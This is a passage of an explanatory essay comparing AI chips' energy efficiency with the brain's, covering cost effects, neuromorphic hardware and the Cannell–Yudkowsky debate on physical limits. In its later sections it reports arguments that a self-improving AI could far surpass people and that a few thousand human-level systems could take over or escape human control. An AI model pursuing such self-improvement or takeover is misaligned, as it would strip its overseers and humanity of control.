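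Uncertainty about the brain affects this comparison far more than the differences between chips do. Carlsmith considers anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, based on how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. An H100 would be almost three times as efficient as the brain at the low end of that range and about 3,600 times less efficient at the high end. Landauer's bound sets a much looser upper limit, since 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. Carlsmith sees less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

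These figures describe how much calculation would be enough to do the brain's work. Simulating its cells in detail would take far more. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation, based on a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain, that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. Carlsmith's standard of matching the brain's work is more relevant to AI companies because they don't need to reproduce its cells.

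How AI compares with the brain also depends on whether we measure energy per task or operations per joule. By Ostrovsky's estimate, a free chatbot's reply uses about 0.6 watt-hours, which would run a brain for 108 seconds. Most people would need longer than that to write a few hundred words, so AI looks slightly more efficient per task. But the reply takes only about 10^14 operations, so the data center does about 46 billion operations per joule, roughly a thousandth of the brain's estimated rate. This is partly because the 0.6 watt-hours include a share of the energy used to develop the model, and because chips run well below their rated speed when they serve users.

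If efficiency kept rising by 40% a year from the H100's release in late 2022, chips would close a 35-fold gap in about eleven years, or around 2033. At the 26% a year measured over a longer period, it would take 15 years. At 16 bits, Rubin is behind the faster schedule, since it is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 and no better than the B200. At 8 bits, it is roughly on schedule, at about 3.5 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the limit for ordinary digital chips is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, which would allow a 35-fold improvement but falls far short of a 3,600-fold one.

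### What an efficiency gain is worth

The value of more efficient hardware depends on what a company is short of. One way to compare the cases is to assume that AI progress follows compute. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so a gain that multiplies compute by *G* is worth ln *G* / ln 5 years of growth. This method probably overstates the benefit, because progress also needs ideas and data.

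To isolate the effect of energy, suppose also that the new hardware costs the same and needs the same number of chips for a given computing capacity. The table shows how much growth each of three efficiency gains would be worth.

| What limits the company | 2-fold gain | 35-fold gain | 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, counting electricity only | 8 days | 16 days | 16 days |
| Money, counting cooling and power equipment too | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
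| Chips | none | none | none |
| Power, with unlimited chips | 5 months | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Power, with unlimited chips, if only the GPUs improve | 2.5 months | 6 months | 6 months |

### If money is the limit

Suppose electricity is a share *s* of the cost of compute, and hardware becomes *k* times as efficient. The electricity cost shrinks to *s*/*k* and the other costs stay the same, so the cost of a unit of compute falls from 1 to

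1 − *s* + *s*/*k* = 1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

If electricity is 7% of the cost (*s* = 7%), doubling efficiency cuts the cost by 3.5%, and a 35-fold gain cuts it by 6.8%. Free electricity would cut it by 7%, so the same budget would buy 7.5% more compute (1/0.93), which is less than three weeks of growth. The first doubling provides half of the possible saving, so the exact size of the efficiency gap between chips and the brain hardly matters to a company with this cost share.

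More efficient computers also give off less heat and need smaller power equipment. According to Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*, electrical systems account for 48% of the construction cost of liquid-cooled data centers in the United States, and mechanical systems, which are mainly for cooling, account for 33%. Applied to the $1.8 billion annual facility cost in Epoch AI's model, these shares come to about $1.5 billion. Adding the $0.59 billion electricity bill brings the total to about 24% of the site's yearly cost. If these costs disappeared, the same money would buy about 32% more compute.

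This result varies somewhat by location. Turner & Townsend gives construction costs from $9.50 per watt in Charlotte to $13.30 in Silicon Valley, before the extra cost of liquid cooling. At Epoch AI's 13% yearly charge, cooling and electrical equipment would cost $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Eliminating both this equipment and the electricity bill would be worth seven to nine weeks of growth. Only new sites could save this much, because owners of existing sites have already paid for the equipment.

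For an H100, which costs $1.17 to $1.40 an hour to own, brain-level efficiency would save less than 9 cents an hour on electricity.

A commenter on the forum post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* asks who would care if a computer running a brain-like algorithm used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, since the electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. At Epoch AI's price, 200 kW costs about $17 an hour, which is more than the minimum wage in most American states. A larger problem is that the commenter leaves out the cost of hardware. About 286 H100s would draw that much power, and owning them would cost more than $300 an hour. The commenter's point holds easily for a single H100, which uses 35 times as much power as a brain.

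### If chips are the limit

A company that cannot get more chips gains almost nothing from using less energy. It has no extra chips to run on the power it saves, and it cannot buy more with the money it saves because the factories have already sold their output. If every company saved the same amount, they might bid up the price of chips.

Compute can still rise if each chip works faster. Heat limits how fast a chip can run, so a more efficient chip could do more work at the same power. Patel estimates that doubling a chip's power might raise its performance by 20%. A chip that became twice as efficient and used all the savings to run faster would gain about the same 20%, which equals six weeks of growth. A 35-fold efficiency gain is about five doublings, and if each added 20%, the chip would be about 2.5 times as fast. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because the chip would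 still have to wait for data from memory.

New generations of chips usually do more calculation per chip as well as per joule. A design that gets more arithmetic from each silicon wafer helps when chips are scarce, but the benefit comes from saving silicon rather than energy.

### If power is the limit

Efficiency is most valuable to a company that can get all the chips it wants but has a fixed grid connection. If each unit of compute needs a hundredth of the power, the site can do 100 times as much calculation, which equals almost three years of growth. A 35-fold efficiency gain equals a little over two years.

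However, the assumption of unlimited chips soon fails. With a 35-fold gain, filling a 1 GW site would take as many chips as 35 GW of data centers use today. That is more than the 20–30 GW of AI chips Patel expects manufacturers to make worldwide in 2026. At the prices in Epoch AI's model, the servers and networking would cost about $840 billion.

Across the industry, a large jump in efficiency would quickly turn a power shortage into a chip shortage. If a lack of power left a fifth of all AI chips idle, putting them to work would raise the compute in use by 25%, equal to about seven weeks of growth. Any further gain would require more chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate would take almost four years to grow 35-fold. A jump to brain-level efficiency would therefore mainly keep power from slowing growth during those years.

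NVIDIA advertises its newest racks to companies that are short of power. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that racks of Rubin chips do up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, the GB300, on recorded coding sessions by AI agents. Koparkar argues that work per megawatt determines revenue at a site with a fixed power supply. The improvement depends on the workload. NVIDIA gives a figure of up to 10 times for a different model, compared with the older GB200.

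Koparkar also reports that those racks cut the cost of a token by up to 35 times, far more than free electricity could. They get more work out of the hardware too, partly by using 4-bit numbers, faster memory and better links between chips, so they would help a company short of money or chips as well as one short of power.

### When only the GPU improves

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center draws 244 watts for every 100 watts its GPUs use. If the GPUs used no power and nothing else changed, the site would need 144 watts instead of 244, so it could run about 1.7 times as many GPUs with the same supply. If cooling and losses also shrank in proportion to the heat, it would need 104 watts and could run about 2.3 times as many.

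GPUs account for 57% of IT power, so with cooling and losses in proportion, compute per watt rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.57 + 0.57/*k*)

Doubling the GPU's efficiency multiplies the site's compute by 1.4, a 10-fold gain multiplies it by 2.1, and a 35-fold gain multiplies it by about 2.3.

The brain's 20 watts, by contrast, cover memory and communication as well as calculation. Chiel and colleagues write that neurons use much of their energy to send signals across synapses, the connections between cells. The brain also uses energy for supporting cells that supply fuel, insulate long connections and clear away waste. If a GPU matched the brain only in arithmetic per joule, its server would still use far more energy for everything else.

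Operators can make some savings outside the GPU without waiting for a new kind of chip. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. Koparkar describes NVIDIA software that manages power across chips, racks and workloads, allowing up to 40% more GPUs on the same supply. At a site short of power but not of chips, running 40% more GPUs at nearly full speed would be worth about as much as doubling every GPU's efficiency.

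### A jump or a faster trend

A one-time jump in efficiency multiplies a company's compute by a fixed factor, after which compute grows at the old rate. Faster yearly improvement in efficiency does little at first, but its effect compounds. Suppose power is the limit, chips are plentiful, and efficiency starts to double every year instead of rising by 40%. The company would have 43% more compute than it otherwise would after one year, 6 times as much after five, and 35 times as much after ten. By then, its gain would match that of a company that had jumped to brain-level efficiency at the start, and would still be growing.

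The jump might also use up improvements that engineers would have made anyway. If brain-level chips were so close to a physical limit that they never improved again, ordinary chips whose efficiency grew 40% a year would catch up in about eleven years.

A new kind of chip would take time to reach data centers. Building a chip factory takes two to three years, and an unfamiliar technology could take longer. But the new chips would spread quickly once factories could make them in normal volumes. When sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old.

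If money is the limit, neither a jump in energy efficiency nor faster improvement can save more than the cost of electricity and the equipment that goes with it. A slowdown in efficiency gains could matter more. AI chips provide 49% more computing power per dollar each year. If all other costs per unit of compute fell that fast for five years while energy efficiency stayed the same, electricity would rise from 7% of the total cost to about 36%. AI companies therefore need energy efficiency to keep improving, even though faster improvement would save them little.

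### Brain-inspired chips

GPUs spend most of their energy multiplying large tables of numbers, and the usual dense calculation uses every number, including those that hardly affect the result. In the parts of the brain responsible for learning, memory and decisions, each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others and is mostly silent, communicating in short bursts. Chiel and colleagues cite research in which the energy use of GPU-like chips rises with the square of the number of neurons, while the brain's rises in direct proportion. Ten times as many neurons would then take 100 times the energy on a chip but 10 times in a brain.

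Neuromorphic chips imitate this way of working. Intel's Loihi 2 calculates and communicates with "spike events," brief signals like those of neurons, so it uses less power when little is happening. It finishes each processing step before starting the next, whereas SpiNNcloud lets many processor cores exchange signals without waiting for each other. Both have dense connections between nearby units and few long ones, which also saves energy. Some commercial neuromorphic chips already process data from sensors, such as cameras designed on the same principle.

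There is much less evidence for language models. In a 2026 overview, Chiel and colleagues argue for more research on brain-inspired hardware, but they report no measurements of a language model's speed, energy use or accuracy on any of these chips. A chip that saves energy when processing a camera's signals may not save energy when running a language model, because it would have to store and move billions of parameters.

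Software is another obstacle. Chiel and colleagues expect event-based communication and sparse calculation to bring little benefit on GPUs and TPUs, which are built for dense arithmetic. Developers therefore have little reason to build models that use these techniques, and without such models, companies have little reason to buy neuromorphic chips. A related idea has already caught on in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token and run well on GPUs.

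Neuromorphic chips also have to compete with GPUs that keep improving. A chip that produced five times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 would have looked impressive in 2025, but Rubin now produces up to ten times as many on some workloads.

### Robots, phones and other battery-powered devices

Energy efficiency matters most in battery-powered devices. A phone battery might hold 15 watt-hours, which cost less than a third of a cent at American household prices. An H100 would drain it in 77 seconds. A processor with the same speed and the brain's efficiency would draw 20 watts and could run for 45 minutes, but the phone would overheat long before then.

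A more realistic phone might devote 5 watts to AI. With an H100's efficiency, it could do the 10^14 operations for a chatbot reply in about 14 seconds, and a full battery would last about 760 replies. With brain-level efficiency, a reply would take 0.4 seconds and the battery would last about 27,000 replies. These are best cases because they assume the chip runs at its rated speed and the phone has enough fast memory to hold the model. Memory is scarce and expensive in 2026, and better efficiency alone would not change that.

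*Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the rise of the personal computer. It cites research showing that calculation per unit of energy doubled every 18 months from 1946 to 2009. Those gains let people move much of their computing from mainframes to personal computers, even though mainframes remained more powerful. AI could make a similar shift if phones and laptops could handle ordinary requests, leaving harder ones to data centers. Because these devices already have a power supply, moving work to them would also reduce the need for new grid connections.

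Robots have a stronger reason to carry their own computers, because a robot that relies on a distant data center can lose its connection or receive an answer too late. Suppose a robot has a 2 kWh battery and uses 300 watts for its motors and sensors. If its computer draws 700 watts, like an H100, the battery lasts two hours. With a 20-watt computer of the same speed, it lasts more than six. A further 35-fold gain in the computer's efficiency would add only about 24 minutes, because the motors and sensors would already be using nearly all the energy.

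## The debate over energy efficiency and human-level AI

Some writers think the brain's efficiency matters because it may show how much further AI could improve after reaching human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, expects a human-level AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people, partly because he thinks evolution left a lot of room for better designs. In a 2021 passage quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he wrote that the brain's computation is "half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows.

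Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, believes the brain is close to the practical limit. He made the case in 2022, in four steps:

1. The brain is about as energy-efficient as any ordinary computer with its size and abilities could be.
2. Computer chips are approaching the same physical limits.
3. The brain's way of learning is probably efficient too, because the same evolutionary process shaped it.
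4. By the time AI matches the brain's efficiency, it will therefore have little hardware improvement left, so a sudden leap far beyond human ability is less likely.

If Yudkowsky's figure is right, chips that matched the brain could still become half a million times more efficient. With efficiency growing 40% a year, that would take about 39 years, but an AI that designed its own chips might do it much sooner. If Cannell is right, chips would stop getting more efficient soon after they matched the brain, no matter who designed them.

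### Adding up the brain's minimum energy

Cannell's calculation starts from Landauer's bound on erasing a bit, about 0.018 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. (One eV is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules.) A bit with so little energy would flip at random half the time. For a bit of energy *E*, the chance of an error is

*α* = *e*^(−*E*/*kT*)

which is about one in 50 at 0.1 eV and less than one in a million billion at 1 eV. Cannell therefore uses 1 eV, more than 50 times Landauer's bound, for a reliable bit.

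He treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometer long, that copy the bit from one to the next and lose up to 1 eV each time. By his estimate the brain has 10^18 nanometers of wiring, which carries about 10 bits a second:

10 bits/s × 10^18 nm × 10^−19 J per bit per nm = 1 watt

Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses need at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell compares a synapse to a circuit that multiplies two numbers, except that the synapse works by moving charged particles. Random variation limits its precision, so *N* particles give only about ½ log₂ *N* bits. Eight bits therefore take about 65,000 particles, which use about 10^−15 joules in total at 0.1 eV each. Multiplying that energy by 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second gives 0.1 to 1 watt.

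The total is one to two watts, or 5–10% of what the brain uses. The result depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in one part of the brain, and 5 bits would take only about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than the estimate assumes. He argues that the most precise synapses would still account for most of the energy.

The separate estimate by Ho and colleagues partly supports him. If the brain is 35 times as efficient as an H100, their limit of about 200 times an H100's efficiency is only about six times the brain's. At 40% a year, chips would reach that limit about five years after matching the brain. But Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation is so wide that the limit could be from about 600 times the brain's efficiency to well below it. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, Carlsmith warns that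 neuroscientists understand too little about how the brain processes information for such estimates to be robust.

### The physical objections

A forum writer called DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Cannell had mixed up what physics forbids with what engineers find difficult. A bit may need 1 eV to be stable, but a machine could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't require thousands of charged particles either. For two 8-bit numbers, a digital circuit has a minimum cost of less than

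2 × 8 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV

or about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. And moving a bit has no minimum cost at all, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that his limits apply to conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. Brains and all current chips work this way. Reversible computers, which recover the energy, might eventually do better, but he pointed out that almost nobody is working on them. He also expects them to be large and very sensitive to noise. But he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently.

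That is a substantial concession, because an AI far better than human engineers might find a way to make reversible computers practical. Cannell responds that in Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI rewrites its own software on ordinary GPUs and has no time to invent a new kind of computer. His response is effective only if the leap takes days rather than ten years.

Experts whom the grantmaker Open Philanthropy consulted in 2020 leaned different ways on how close the brain is to the limits of energy efficiency. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimized an organ that uses so much energy, and says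 physicists see reversible computing as a non-starter. Both could be right if the minimum energy achievable in practice is far above Landauer's limit.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's analysis but could not judge it, and offered money for careful reviews in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). One commenter asked how the brain could be near any limit when each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules, which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a number, multiplies by it and updates it, and that doing so precisely takes many particles. The commenter was not persuaded that it takes 10,000.

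Much of the debate was about the energy that chips lose in their wires. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that Cannell's limit is not fundamental. Switching a transistor reliably takes about 500 millivolts, while 0.7 millivolts is enough to send a readable signal along a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, their wires lose roughly half a million times more energy than necessary. Avoiding this would take billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch. Some such switches exist as laboratory prototypes, but Byrnes doubts they will reach commercial chips soon.

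Another entrant, spxtr, tested Cannell's limit on an ordinary coaxial cable. Cannell's minimum is about 10 femtojoules per bit for each millimeter of wire. A 100-meter cable that receives a 1-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second:

0.906 W ÷ 160 billion bits/s ÷ 100,000 mm ≈ 0.06 femtojoules

If a cable can beat the limit by a factor of more than 100, the limit is not a law of physics. But this does not show that chips could do as well, because their wires are much thinner than the cable.

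DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil, one of Ho's co-authors, shared the prize. Gietelink Oldenziel, judging as a layman, writes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that the debate left him "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view and that the model of wires is probably invalid. Cannell's practical claim holds up better than his physics, because nobody in the debate described a realistic way to make ordinary chips half a million times more efficient.

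### Using more energy instead

Even if chips can't become much more efficient than the brain, an AI can run on a very large number of them. Habryka, a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, points out that a superintelligent AI could build a brain the size of a factory. The skull limits a human brain to about 20 watts, while a 1 GW data center draws as much power as 50 million brains.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the economic argument to Cannell in 2022. He believed that energy was less than 10% of the cost of compute, which agrees with the 7% in Epoch AI's later model. The builders of human-level AI would therefore buy as much energy as they needed. They want to match the brain's abilities, not its energy efficiency, just as the inventors of aircraft wanted to fly and did not care whether they used more energy than birds.

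Cannell objected that an AI using a billion times as much energy as a brain would be too expensive to train. Kokotajlo agreed, but replied that a factor of 1,000 would not matter and that Cannell himself estimated GPUs to be only about 100 times less energy-efficient than the brain. Electricity prices support both points. At 8.34 cents per kWh, running a brain's 20 watts would cost about a sixth of a cent an hour. A thousand times as much energy would cost $1.67 an hour, and a billion times as much would cost $1.7 million an hour.

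Cannell also argued that extra energy would not make an AI think faster. He estimated that a brain-sized network needs the memory of about 1,000 GPUs, which could run about 1,000 copies of it at once, but only at roughly human speed. Adding more GPUs would allow more copies to run without making each one faster. This may be true of networks that large, but much smaller ones have turned out to be very useful. Cannell puts the speed of human thought at about 10 tokens a second. The Kimi model has about 1/200 as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and it can write 64 to 141 tokens a second for each user.

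### The minimum-wage test

Byrnes argued in the prize discussion that a machine as capable as a person could use 1,000 times the brain's power and its electricity would still cost much less per hour than his local minimum wage. He originally used a multiple of 10,000, assuming that the brain uses 12 watts and electricity costs 10 cents per kWh. That comes to $12 an hour, compared with the Massachusetts minimum wage of $14.25 at the time. He lowered the multiple to 1,000 after a reader pointed out that the brain uses closer to 20 watts.

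The table tests both versions at Epoch AI's electricity price and at the price of off-grid solar power in West Texas.

| Power relative to the brain | Power | Cost per hour at 8.34¢ per kWh | Cost per hour at 27¢ per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 times (one H100) | 0.7 kW | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $1.67 | $5.40 |
| 4,300 times | 87 kW | $7.25 | $23 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $17 | $54 |

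Running a human-level AI on 1,000 times the brain's power would cost less in electricity than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, even with solar power. At 10,000 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost more than the minimum wage in Massachusetts and many other places. At Epoch AI's electricity price, the federal minimum wage would cover only about 4,300 times the brain's power.

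The chips would again cost far more than the electricity. Owning the about 29 H100s that draw 20 kW costs $33 to $40 an hour, so the machine could compete with many professionals but not with a minimum-wage worker. This supports Byrnes' broader point, because whether the machine was worth running would depend on the price of the chips.

### A cap on the number of AI systems

Cannell accepted much of this. He agreed that the cost of energy would probably not hold back the first human-level systems, and in 2023 he called GPU production by far the main bottleneck. But he argued that energy would limit how many such systems could run. He took 5 terawatts as an upper limit on the world's power production:

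5 trillion W ÷ 20,000 W = 250 million systems

The world generates an average of about 3.5 terawatts of electricity. If each human-level AI system needed 20 kilowatts, this could power at most 175 million systems, fewer than the number of people in the United States. The limit would be higher if each system needed less power.

| Power per system | On the 30 GW that AI chips needed at the end of 2025 | On all the world's electricity |
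|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 1.5 million | 175 million |
| 1 kW, Cannell's estimate for early systems | 30 million | 3.5 billion |
| 20 watts, like a brain | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |

Energy efficiency matters much more for the number of AI systems that can run than for their cost. Cutting each system's power use from 1 kW to 20 watts would save a company only a few percent of its spending, but it would let the same power supply run 50 times as many systems.

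Cannell's critics doubt that the cap would make AI much safer. Byrnes thinks a few thousand human-level systems could be enough to take over, since some dictators have conquered large parts of the world with only a single human brain. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control long before AI reaches the equivalent of a billion brains. He also considers energy a poor measure of ability, because SpaceX's staff can do far more than the same number of high school students without eating more.

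Kokotajlo and Cannell came closer to agreement about the long run. Kokotajlo suggested that energy might become the main cost if chips got cheaper but not more efficient. Cannell agreed that energy's share would probably rise, either for that reason or because slower progress would let chips keep their value longer. In Epoch AI's cost model, halving the yearly cost of servers and networking would raise electricity's share from 7% to about 11%. Making chips last 20 years would have about the same effect. Even if the hardware were free, the share would be only 22%, because buildings would still cost money. Electricity would become a dominant cost only if buildings also got much cheaper or chips used more power.

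### What has happened since 2022

As of late 2026, AI does a lot of expert work, including software engineering and mathematical research, on hardware that is less efficient than the brain by most estimates. As Kokotajlo and Byrnes argued, AI companies did not need to match the brain's efficiency first. Cannell had not expected them to either, since he thought early human-level systems would run on GPUs and use much more power than a brain.

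The extra energy AI uses has mattered little in training. A brain uses about 5,300 kWh in 30 years. Training a recent frontier model uses around 120 million kWh, more than 20,000 times as much, yet electricity is only about 4–7% of the training cost. The developer can also run many copies of the trained model, whereas every person has to learn from scratch.

The critics were less accurate about how easily companies could get power. Byrnes expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity, and thought making more chips would be far harder than making enough solar cells to power them. Chips and memory probably do limit the world's AI capacity more than power does in 2026, but power has been scarcer at some sites. Kokotajlo was right that AI companies would pay for energy, but paying more does not always get them power in time. Cannell had warned that both power and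 chip production would be hard to increase quickly.

Chip production has still grown a lot. Cannell noted in 2023 that NVIDIA made fewer than a million high-end GPUs a year, and Epoch AI expects the company to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Even if efficiency stopped improving, compute could keep growing as long as companies could add chips and power.

That growth takes months or years of construction, so an AI that leapt far ahead within days would have to rely mainly on better software for chips already running. Cannell's physical limits don't show how much better the software could get. One critic in the prize discussion accepted all his points about hardware but thought they fell far short of ruling out a leap. Cannell does argue that the brain's learning methods leave little room for improvement, but he calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative." The cost of reaching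 a given benchmark score has fallen rapidly, and much of that fall is due to software. This shows that earlier AI systems were far from efficient, but not how far AI software could surpass the brain.
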